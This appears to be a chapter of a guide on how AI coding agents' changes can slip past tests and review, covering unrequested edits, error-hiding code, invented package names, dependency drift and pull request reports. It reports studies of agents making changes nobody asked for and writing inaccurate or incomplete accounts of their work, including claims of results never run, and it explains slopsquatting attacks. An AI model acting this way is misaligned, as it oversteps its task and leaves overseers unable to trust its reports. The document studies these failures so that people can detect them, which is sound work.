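The first two rows are the best examples of changes that tests miss. A tree is a branching structure, such as a shop's categories and subcategories, and a recursive function processes it by calling itself for each branch. Recursive code is easy to read but can fail on a very deep tree. A sliding window updates a running total by adding the newest number and subtracting the oldest instead of adding everything up again. For a total over 365 days, this replaces 364 additions with one addition and one subtraction.

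The third row involves eval, a command that is a security risk because it runs any text as code. If visitors to a website can supply that text, they may be able to run their own commands. The word "prototype" in the prompt made eval much more common, and programs written with that cue passed the tests more often than those written for an "interview". Someone who compared the two prompts only by test results would have preferred the riskier one.

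The last row, which Narula and colleagues use to show that the effect extends to practical tasks, is weaker evidence. Only 11% of the programs written with the memory cue passed the tests, so testing would have exposed most of them.

The meaningless cues produced an average difference of 26 points, with a median of zero. The average probably overstates their influence because it uses the largest gap among nine or ten cues, each tested with only five programs. Even without a change in wording, 16.5% of the prompts led to more than one algorithm when repeated. A model that chose between two methods by coin toss would usually show a gap of at least 60 points on this measure. The Fibonacci task gives better evidence of the cues' influence. Models used the loop that stores two numbers in 35% of programs without a cue, but in 68% to 84% when the prompt included a meaningless code.

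The cues with a clear meaning had larger and more consistent effects. Narula and colleagues ran six prompts 20 times each on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and each model used the same method in all 20 runs of a given prompt. Both models traversed a tree recursively when the prompt had no cue and switched to a memory-saving method when the prompt emphasized memory.

Harder inputs revealed some of the hidden differences. On a tree 2,000 levels deep, 30% of the recursive programs failed, compared with 19% of those that kept their own list of items to visit. The choice of method mattered, but many programs failed for other reasons. The study does not show how often a model would compare every pair of addresses on a mailing list, because its task on finding duplicates included only fast methods.

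Naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable remedy. In 120 runs with three models, every program passed and 118 used the requested method, counting close synonyms. This also helped with correctness. When GPT-5 was prompted to act as a computer science professor, it tried an advanced Fibonacci method in four of five programs, and all five failed. All five programs written when the prompt asked for that method directly worked.

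Someone who does not program cannot name an algorithm. She could say instead that the list may grow to 100,000 addresses, but this is less reliable, because cues about speed shifted the models strongly towards faster methods in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Newer models may respond differently, and each task involved only one small piece of code, without the surrounding project that a coding agent would see.

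### Bug fixes that change more than the bug

An agent that fixes a bug can also alter code that was working. ChannelNews, a French trade publication, reported that agents make about four other changes for every bug they fix. The figure comes from Curtail, a company that sells software-testing tools, and ChannelNews seems to have misread it. Curtail's *AI coding hallucinations* (2026, updated in November) gives the number of unrequested changes per trial, and each trial contains 18 bugs.

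Curtail ran 2,179 main trials and 30 additional ones, with 88 models from 24 companies and laboratories. The table shows the results for five leading models without Curtail's product. The last column shows the number of changes per bug fixed, which is approximate because the two figures do not always cover the same trials.

| Model | Unrequested changes per trial | Bugs fixed, out of 18 | Unrequested changes per bug fixed |
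|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.27 | 14.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.43 | 14.1 | 0.39 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 3.67 | 13.3 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.70 | 12.7 | 0.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1.67 | 12.7 | 0.13 |

These models made about one unrequested change for every two to eight bugs they fixed, far below four per bug.

Curtail counted changes in what the program did, not changed lines. It ran each model's patch (its set of edits) and looked for differences in behaviour unrelated to the 18 bugs. It then removed the edits one at a time and ran the program again to find which edit had caused each difference. A mistake that affected nine parts of the program therefore counted once. Renaming a variable would not count if the program still worked the same way.

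The task may have encouraged extra changes. Curtail's *AI-Generated Code Safety and Security*, which covers an earlier round of 17 models, says the company planted the bugs in a program padded to about 300,000 lines and the agents had to find them. An agent looking for unknown bugs has to decide what is wrong, so it may "repair" something that was fine. It has less reason to do so when a user reports one particular fault.

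Curtail also has an interest in the result. Its main product, ReGrade, compares a program's behaviour before and after a change, so the company gains if agents appear to cause damage that ordinary tests miss. It ran the earlier round with the US Air Force Research Laboratory but discloses that it paid for all of it. The benchmark and data from that round are public, so other researchers can check them.

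Curtail's *More bugs fixed* (2026) reports that 191 (35%) of 548 AI patches that passed every functional test "silently broke behavior". Its examples of what such tests miss include a changed date format and a list that became another type of data. Either change could break another program that relies on the old format, but would do no harm if nothing relied on it. The 35% is therefore better evidence of how much tests miss than of how often users would be harmed.

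Academic studies have found unnecessary edits too. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tested nine models on 5,751 programs, each with one to four planted bugs that a change to a single line could fix. The prompt told the models to make as few edits as possible. The main measure was *precision*, the share of edited lines that a successful repair needed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{necessary lines in successful repairs}}{\text{all lines the model edited}}$$

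If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both but edits eight lines, its precision is 2/8, or 25%. The study used a slightly more lenient version, which accepts repairs that need up to two extra lines per bug.

Programs from GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often (76.1% and 75.7% of the time), but GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of only 39.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest of the nine, at 71.8%. Test results alone would not have shown this difference. Claude Code's precision was only about 50% even when it could run the tests.

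An edit that does not fix the bug lowers precision even if it is on the right line, so GPT-5.1-Codex did not necessarily make 60% of its edits in unrelated code. The researchers also removed 1,838 easy programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly, which lowered the average precision.

For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in 400 programs and measured how much more text each model changed than the smallest known repair required. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote too much. When told to preserve the original code, models cut the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on the study's scale, and produced slightly more repairs that worked.

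The two academic studies measure extra text, and Curtail measures extra behaviour. A model might rewrite 20 lines without changing what the program does, or break an important feature by editing a single line. Together, the studies support the claim that current models often change more than a bug fix requires, but they do not support any one figure for harmful changes per fix.

Agents also edit code when there is no bug left to fix. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks that needed no code changes. The ETH SRI Lab in Zurich reports that GLM-5 and the Claude models usually tried to reproduce the bug first, found that it was already gone and changed nothing. Most of the other models started editing without checking.

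### Errors that the program hides

AI-written repairs often include extra code to handle errors. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox*, a post from the makers of a coding agent, claims that agents are nearly twice as likely as humans to add it. Such code can keep a program running through a brief fault, but it can also hide a fault that someone needs to know about.

For example, the bookshop might ask a courier company's server for the price of each delivery:

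```
def delivery_price(order):
    try:
        return courier.get_price(order)
    except Exception:
        return 4.99
```

The line "except Exception" catches almost every kind of error that occurs after "try", including mistakes in the shop's own code, and the program then returns 4.99 instead of stopping. This looks like careful programming because the customer sees a price instead of an error page when the courier's server fails. But if the shop's key to the courier's service expires, every customer will pay 4.99 for delivery, even for a heavy box that costs the shop 18. The program will record no error, so the owner may not find out until she compares her delivery income with the courier's bills.

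A test will pass if it replaces the courier with a stand-in that always quotes 7.50. If the agent also writes a test for when the courier's server is down, that test will probably check for 4.99, and it will pass too. A safer version would alert the owner and tell the customer that the price is temporarily unavailable.

The program might also fall back on another company:

```
try:
    heronmail.send(message)
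except Exception:
    tidepost.send(message)
```

A backup email provider can be a good idea, but the owner needs to know that her customers' addresses will go to Tidepost whenever Heronmail fails. On a normal day the program never contacts Tidepost, so even a log of network connections would show nothing unusual. If the agent made a mistake in the line of code for Heronmail, every message will go through Tidepost, and a test that checks only whether the message was sent will still pass.

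Nobody seems to have published a count of how often agents write code like this. The nearest measurement is of security patches that remove a bug's symptom but leave its cause. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. The researchers checked whether each AI patch stopped the crash that revealed the bug, then ran the tests that the project's maintainers had written for their own patch. A third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests.

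One of the bugs was in PHP, a programming language used for many websites. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting any unusual input, but PHP is supposed to accept some of those inputs. That patch and a correct repair both passed all of PHP's existing tests, and their results differed only on the maintainers' new test. The researchers call a patch that blocks the crash but leaves the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it makes people think the problem is solved. However, at least one failed patch was a correct repair whose own test had clashed with the maintainers' test file.

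In contrast, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimates that only 1.85% of its results were wrong repairs that passed the tests. The rate is probably lower mainly because the benchmark kept a planted bug only if the existing tests could detect it, whereas a real project's tests may never have covered a newly discovered fault.

Asking a model to review its own work may not help unless the question is specific. In more than 3,000 trials for Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a newsletter writer had five models write code prone to ten common failures, then review it. The models caught the critical failure 13% of the time, though that figure depends on one person's choice of failures and has not been peer reviewed. In one example, the code retried failed requests after one second, then two, then four. This works for a single user, but if a server fails and thousands of programs retry on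 the same schedule, they can overload it again. When the writer asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the code simultaneously, every model explained the problem and suggested random delays. The bookshop owner could ask a similarly specific question, such as "What will customers see if the courier's server is down, and how will I find out?"

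## Libraries that were not needed, do not exist or change after installation

The diff for the bookshop's date fix contained the line "from zonedate import local_date". A reader can tell from this line that the program now uses zonedate, but not whether it needed the library, who published it, or which other packages came with it. One import can bring in thousands of lines of other people's code that never appear in the diff.

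### Libraries that models use out of habit

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested which Python libraries models pick when the user names none. It used 525 short tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with reference solutions. Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, each attempted every task three times. Each answer had to use at least one external library, meaning one that does not come with Python.

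All eight models used the same three libraries most: NumPy for arithmetic, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. They often used NumPy where the reference solution did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, imported it for 340 tasks, and the reference solution did not use it in 152 of these (45%). This share was at least 35% for every model.

One task involves calculating the mean of several lists of random numbers. Either of these lines calculates a mean, but only the first needs NumPy:

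```
average = numpy.mean(numbers)
average = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A difference from the reference solution does not prove that a library was unnecessary, because another good programmer might have used NumPy too. The prompt also required an external library, even for tasks that needed none. To check the effect of this requirement, Twist and colleagues repeated the test on two models with softer wording. Use of the common libraries hardly fell when the prompt made external libraries optional or did not mention them. It fell clearly only when the researchers instructed the models to use Python's built-in code "unless strictly necessary".

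Twist and colleagues also argue that the models draw on too few libraries, since each used only 32 to 39 across all the tasks, but the reference solutions used only 34. Their results for new projects are better evidence that the models choose libraries by habit. When they asked each model 100 times for the initial code of a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer library that had been gaining followers on GitHub faster. But an established library is often a sensible choice, because its users have had longer to find its faults.

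Asking a model which library is best gives some idea of which one it will use. The models' rankings correlated significantly with the libraries in their code in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and project, but this measure understates the agreement. All eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first for a database project and used it in at least 99% of their programs. None of these eight correlations was significant, apparently because the measure also includes the lower-ranked libraries, which the models almost never used.

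Coding agents that work in existing projects seem to use a wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents in public GitHub projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, perhaps because the projects already used many of them. About 22% of the pull requests imported an external library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency to the manifest.

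The 1.3% figure may be too low. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, and those nine added about 11 libraries each. Their search may have detected newly created manifests but missed single lines added to existing ones.

An unneeded library shows in the diff as an import line. If the library is new to the project, the manifest also lists it, and the lock file lists any dependencies installed with it. The tests pass, and the agent may not mention the library in its summary. A well-known library such as NumPy usually does little harm beyond making the program larger and adding a package to keep up to date.

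### Package names that a model invents

Programmers install most Python libraries from PyPI and most JavaScript libraries from npm. These are public *registries*, which store libraries as downloadable packages. A person or agent installs a package by running a command such as "pip install" followed by the package's name.

Unless a model looks up a package's name, it predicts the name from patterns in its training data, as it does the rest of its answer. Many real names follow a pattern, such as "react-" followed by a word for what the package does, so a model can easily produce a plausible name that belongs to no package.

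Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) describes react-codeshift, a package name that a researcher at the security company Aikido found in AI-written instructions for coding agents. npm had no package with that name. The model had probably merged two real names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name spread to 237 projects on GitHub as people copied the instructions.

If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails with an error and the user loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, note which suggested packages do not exist, and upload malicious code under those names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) points out that the attacker needs only an email address, because PyPI and npm publish new packages without checking them first.

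The next user who receives the same suggestion sees the installation succeed. A package can run code while it installs, so a coding agent could run an attacker's code before its user sees a diff.

This attack is called *slopsquatting*, from "slop", a word for poor AI output, and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelt versions of popular names. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the term in April 2025 while discussing registries' error logs. The logs record failed requests for packages that do not exist, so they would show which invented names people were trying to install.

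### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues ran the largest study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which they later presented at the USENIX Security conference. They generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Half of the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and the rest were tasks an LLM had written from descriptions of popular packages.

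The models referred to packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those references (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all of them OpenAI's, and 21.7% for open-source models. Many of the open-source models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so their size may explain the gap better than their openness.

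Few of these names came from installation commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. To find the others, Spracklen and colleagues asked each model which packages its code needed and which it would use for the task. A user might ask similar questions after an error about a missing package, but the count probably also includes some names that the program never used.

An invented library name is useful to an attacker only if the model produces it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name appeared in all ten answers, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker could therefore find many names that recur reliably by repeating prompts. However, 81% of the invented names were produced by only one model each, so most would reach only that model's users.

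Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek's open model was no worse than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

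Churilov concludes that the new models are about level with the best of 2024. This comparison is approximate because Churilov took names from installation commands and import lines, instead of asking the models for them as the other study did.

Import lines can also make a correct program look wrong, because the name in a Python import line may differ from the package's name. For example, "import cv2" uses the package opencv-python. Churilov initially counted some of these names as invented packages, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower, partly for this reason. Some rarer mismatches probably remain, which would make the true rates lower still.

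Small models still perform much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Nearly half of the names from one very small model, Qwen-1.5b, were made up. Giving the models information about real packages reduced the Python rate to 11.5%.

None of these three studies tested coding agents that can search a registry or correct themselves after a failed installation. Such agents probably leave fewer invented names in finished programs. But installing a library with an invented name fails only until someone registers that name.

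### What happens to invented names

Attackers have registered a small share of the invented names. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 names (about 1%) had become real packages within roughly six months. One had contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, some of which may be harmless packages whose authors happened to choose the same name.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the study began. The registries had already removed the malware. These cases do not show that the attackers got the names from an AI model.

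Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports that the security company Koi Security linked PhantomRaven, an attack campaign discovered in October 2025, to slopsquatting because of its package names. The article also describes a harmless experiment by the researcher Bar Lanyado. AI models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli instead of the correct huggingface_hub, so he registered an empty package under the wrong name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

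Some of those downloads may have been automatic, because security scanners and copies of the registry also fetch new packages. But the experiment includes one clear case of people trusting the name, in which Alibaba put the incorrect installation command in the documentation of one of its projects.

Checking that a package exists does not show that it is the right one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that a recent paper had given as examples of inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files when the user needs tabula-py. The tabula package arranges text into tables and was last updated in 2012.

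An invented package name appears in the installation command and usually in the manifest, but it looks like any other unfamiliar name. Once someone has registered it, the lock file records it as a normal package. Tests would probably expose tabula, because it lacks the functions the program needs, but they might miss a malicious package that copies a real library and adds a few lines to steal passwords. An automated check can look at a package's age and publisher, but a user who reads only the agent's summary would have no reason to suspect anything.

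### One fixed release, fifteen sets of dependencies

Even a genuine, reviewed package can later run with different software beneath it. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports a case that James Lagermann found in the lab of his employer, the security company Corelight. It involved a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that lets an AI coding assistant use other tools on the user's behalf.

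The assistant's configuration named one exact release of the server and stayed the same for five weeks, but over that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including one that handles encryption. No AI model chose these changes, but they affect the user much as a silent modification would, because the software that ran was no longer what someone had approved.

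The bookshop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its manifest specifies exactly version 2.1 of zonedate, and zonedate needs version 3.0 or later of another package, clockbase. On Wednesday, clockbase's author releases version 3.5.

| Package | Installed on Monday | Installed on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| zonedate | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| clockbase | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The manifest is identical on both days. It fixes zonedate, but zonedate's own requirements decide which versions of clockbase are acceptable.

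Library authors have good reasons to accept a range of versions. If two libraries each required a different exact version of clockbase, a Python program could not normally use both. Ranges also let users get security fixes without a new release of every library.

However, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If each of 69 packages had two acceptable versions, there could be up to 2⁶⁹ (about 590 billion billion) sets of versions. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, puts the number of valid sets for one release of webpack, a tool for building websites, at about 6.2 × 10⁴².

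In the Corelight case, the versions changed through the following steps:

1. The assistant asked uvx, a program that downloads and starts Python packages, to run the exact release named in the configuration.
2. uvx read the release's list of direct dependencies, which left their versions open.
3. It chose versions that were then available on PyPI, and did the same for the packages that those dependencies needed.
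4. It stored the result and reused it for most later launches.
5. Whenever it had to rebuild the stored copy, it chose versions again and picked up newer releases.

The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most launches reused a stored copy, but uvx had accumulated 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. Each rebuild could install a version that an attacker has tampered with, even if the registry removes that version within hours. Help Net Security does not report that this happened to Corelight, but such an attack could have done considerable damage because the servers on that workstation could reach 11 management systems, including the firewall.

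Corelight also examined 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended setup would download dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every new installation or build. Lagermann says every administrator he has spoken to used at least one such server, but does not say how many he has spoken to.

Changes like these sometimes come to light when something breaks. In a discussion from the Lean community (2025), whose members use a programming language for mathematical proofs, a developer traced a fault in an MCP server to uvx's automatic updates. He fixed it by requiring exactly version 1.12.3 of one dependency instead of 1.12.3 or later. This prevents the same fault but does not lock the other packages to specific versions.

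Coding agents also leave some dependency versions open in the projects they edit. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added, but that count includes open ranges such as ">=1.0". Even an exact version number fixes only that package, not the packages it depends on.

### What a lock file guarantees, and what it costs

A lock file closes this gap because it covers the indirect dependencies too. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* explains that a well-designed lock file also records a *hash* of each package, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone replaces the file but keeps the version number, the hash no longer matches and the installer can refuse the package.

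The guarantee holds only if the installer uses the lock file. The server in the Corelight case came with a lock file that included hashes, but uvx ignored it and worked from the list of direct dependencies. A lock file also does not make a package safe. If the project's developers create the file while a malicious version is current, every later installation from that file will install the malicious version.

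Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each one to an exact version of its source code, installed it once from a complete lock file with hashes, turned off update checks, and started it directly instead of through uvx. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages never changed.

This result is unsurprising, since nothing was left to update the packages. The test shows that the servers could run for two weeks without the constant updates, but Corelight changed several things at once, so the effect of each change is unknown.

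Freezing software prevents unwanted changes, but it also keeps out security fixes. When Corelight used a lock file to freeze one of the servers, the file held 40 packages at older versions than uvx would have installed that day. Some of those packages were important for security.

Someone therefore has to update the lock file. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known security flaws every night. If he finds one, he updates the server the next morning and records the change. The bookshop owner is unlikely to do this herself, so an outdated lock file could eventually be a greater risk for her than automatic updates, especially if strangers can reach the software over the internet.

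Without an enforced lock file, library versions can drift without any sign in the agent's summary, the diff or the manifest, because nobody has edited the project. Tests can catch the change only if someone reruns them with the new versions and those versions break something the tests cover. Otherwise, someone can find it only by comparing the packages installed on the computer that runs the program with an earlier list. An enforced lock file prevents new versions from being installed until someone edits the file, and that edit appears in the diff.

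## Pull request descriptions that leave changes out

An updated lock file shows new library versions in the diff, but a user who does not read diffs will miss them there and is more likely to read the agent's description of its work. In a team, reviewers may also use this description to decide which parts of a pull request to open.

*Message-code inconsistency* is a mismatch between a description and the code change it accompanies. Suppose the bookshop's agent submits its date fix as a pull request. The description "Added a test for customers in Tokyo" would be false if the diff contained no such test. "Fixed the time zone in order confirmations" would be true, but it would omit the new email provider. The owner could catch the false claim by looking for the test, but nothing in the second description would lead her to check the email provider.

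### How the main study scored descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. The requests came from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks), and the projects had already accepted or closed all of them. Each description received a similarity score from 0 to 1:

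$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

The three parts measure the following:

- *s<sub>s</sub>*: whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code
- *s<sub>f</sub>*: whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests
- *s<sub>t</sub>*: whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix

Gong and colleagues counted a description as seriously inconsistent if it scored below 0.61. If a description mentions tests but the diff changes no test files, *s<sub>f</sub>* could be 0, which would limit the total to 0.60 and put it below the threshold. A description that is far too short for its diff loses at most 0.3, so it can still score 0.70 and pass. The score is therefore better at catching false claims about files than at catching omissions. The bookshop's description would probably pass, because one sentence is a suitable length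 for a seven-line diff.

To choose the cut-off, two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned. With that cut-off, the score flagged 406 of the 23,247 requests, or 1.7%. The researchers then checked another 374 flagged requests, for a total of 974 checked by hand.

### False claims and omissions

Of the 974 descriptions, 432 were partly or wholly misaligned. Of those 432, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, which was the most common error, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholder or generic text. The true share of omissions may be higher than 22.0%, because many of the cases were found using the score, which tends to miss omissions.

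Some of the false claims probably came from unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent describes a plan but never writes the code, its description is false, but it has not hidden a change.

An omission can do more damage. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from before coding agents, a 2018 attack on the widely used JavaScript library event-stream. Someone added a dependency that contained code for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets, with a commit message that described a routine update, and nobody noticed for several months.

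### Differences between agents and tasks

The table shows how often each agent's descriptions were seriously inconsistent, the most common type of error (where Gong and colleagues give one), and how often projects accepted the pull requests.

| Agent | Requests | Seriously inconsistent | Most common error | Accepted if consistent | Accepted if inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | False claims (74.0%) | 59.4% | 3.4% |
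| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | Omissions (52.8%) | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | – | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | Omissions (41.9%) | 87.2% | 62.5% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | Omissions (41.0%) | 58.3% | 45.5% |

Copilot wrote 12% of the pull requests but 58% of the inconsistent descriptions, so the overall predominance of false claims largely reflects Copilot's descriptions.

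The rate of serious inconsistency was highest for routine maintenance (4.0%) and refactoring (3.5%), or reorganising code without changing what it does. It was 2.1% for bug fixes and 1.0% each for tests and documentation. False claims made up more than half of the errors in test and bug-fix pull requests, but omissions were the most common error in refactoring, at 40.5%.

A likely reason is that refactoring touches many parts of a program, and a phrase such as "cleaned up the email code" seems to cover them all. Omissions are especially misleading in a description of refactoring because the reader expects the program to behave as before. *The Invisible Hand*, the study of replaced services, suggests that models tend to swap a service when they restructure a program.

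### Why the true rate is probably above 1.7%

On the 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score flagged 31 descriptions as misaligned, of which 23 were correct and 8 were false alarms (a precision of 0.742). It missed 19 of the 42 misaligned descriptions (a recall of 0.548).

If the same precision and recall held for all 23,247 requests, about 550 descriptions (2.4%) would be misaligned. But the researchers balanced their sample across score ranges, so flagged requests made up about 5% of the sample and only 1.7% of the full set. This makes the recall look better than it would be in the full set. In the sample, 19 of the 569 unflagged requests were misaligned. If that share held for every unflagged request, the total would be about 1,060 (4.6%). This estimate may be too high, because the sample probably contained more borderline cases than the full set.

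Both estimates, like the original 1.7%, count partly aligned descriptions as aligned. A description that reports the date fix accurately but leaves out the new email provider might well be rated partly aligned, in which case none of the three percentages would include it.

Two other studies are more reassuring. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their diffs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents' commit messages, the short notes saved with each change, scored slightly higher for similarity (0.72 against 0.68), but their pull request descriptions matched those messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88).

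However, a description can closely resemble a diff and still omit one important line, so high similarity is weak evidence that nothing is missing. When Gong and colleagues tried a model that compares texts by meaning, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

### Do reviewers catch omissions?

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with seriously inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the others. This suggests that reviewers notice the problem, but Copilot accounts for much of the gap. Without Copilot's pull requests, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%.

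Projects accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 inconsistent requests. If many of those contained no finished code, projects could not have accepted them even with accurate descriptions. Inconsistent requests also drew fewer comments than the others, an average of 0.37 against 0.64. That fits better with maintainers closing abandoned work than with reviewers objecting to a misleading description.

For Cursor, whose errors were mostly omissions, acceptance fell only from 73.3% to 67.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers may therefore catch omissions less often than false claims, possibly because they can check for a feature the description promises but have no reason to look for a change it leaves out.

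Gong and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and their figures support it only weakly. With just 31 cases, the true acceptance rate for Cursor's inconsistent pull requests could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 81%. Omissions were also the most common error for Codex and in refactoring, yet acceptance fell from 87.2% to 62.5% for Codex and from 78.1% to 42.6% for refactoring. Neither group isolates the effect of omissions, because Codex had almost as many placeholders as omissions and the refactoring requests include Copilot's. Gong and colleagues do not report acceptance by type of error, which would allow a direct comparison. Some reviewers may also have noticed the undescribed change and approved of it.

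### What agents' closing reports omit

Someone who works alone with an agent usually gets a closing report instead of a pull request description.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with the actions recorded in 5,115 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are unavoidable. A typical session had 59 actions, including every file the agent opened, and a report that listed them all would be as long as the record.

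They also found that when an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. An agent that planned to fix a date and ended up replacing the email provider might therefore report only the date fix. But the comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing files, so it cannot show which changes the reports left out.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reader could learn from agents' reports. An AI model answered 4,799 questions about the agents' work on 37 programming tasks, including questions about failed attempts and remaining risks. It answered 52.0% correctly from the reports and 92.7% from the full record. Even at the end of 30 successful repairs, it answered 57.1% correctly from the reports and 91.9% from the full record. In one task, the agent had discovered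 that a password change could cause a server error when some users returned on another device, but its progress reports did not explain this.

The reports often mentioned the event, but too vaguely. Two people who checked a sample of the missing information attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to this vagueness. Adding a bare mention of an event did not help the reader, so writing only "improved email sending" would be little better than leaving the change out. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports, correct answers rose by about 8 percentage points, even though the reports stayed about the same length.

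AI models wrote and answered the questions, some of which covered details that a supervisor might not need. The gap was still 36 points on 125 questions that two models both rated as relevant to supervision.

The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The bookshop owner would probably get a correct answer to "Which company sends our emails now?", but she would have to suspect a change before she thought to ask. Each question was about a particular fact, so the result does not show how well agents would answer "What did you change that I didn't ask for?"

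The reports that agents write when they finish a task also often contain false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.2%). In one case, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing domains. The agent changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", although other controls on the page still used text boxes. The rate is much higher than Gong and colleagues' 1.7% partly because a report was counted if it contained even one such claim.

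User complaints do not show how common omissions are, because developers cannot object to omissions they do not notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified 16,118 problems that developers had objected to in 20,574 sessions. Of these problems, 22.6% involved agents inaccurately reporting their own work, and this share grew over time even as problems overall became rarer.

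### Checking a description against the code

One way to check a report is to compare each claim with the record of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector that does this with GPT-6 Astra. In a test on 2,356 claims, it found 87.0% of the false or unsupported ones, and it was right about 90.9% of the claims it flagged. The same model found only 59.7% when the researchers simply asked it to look for such claims.

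An agent's record can show that a convincing claim in its report is unsupported. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required results in both practice cases, but the record showed that it had never run the final version of the file.

An automated judge can also accept too many claims. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used accepted 67% of a sample, while a person who checked the same claims accepted 36%.

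A judge that only checks whether a description's claims are true cannot detect omissions, however accurate it is. "Fixed the time zone in order confirmations" would pass because it is true, even if the pull request also made changes the description doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour reports that leave things out.

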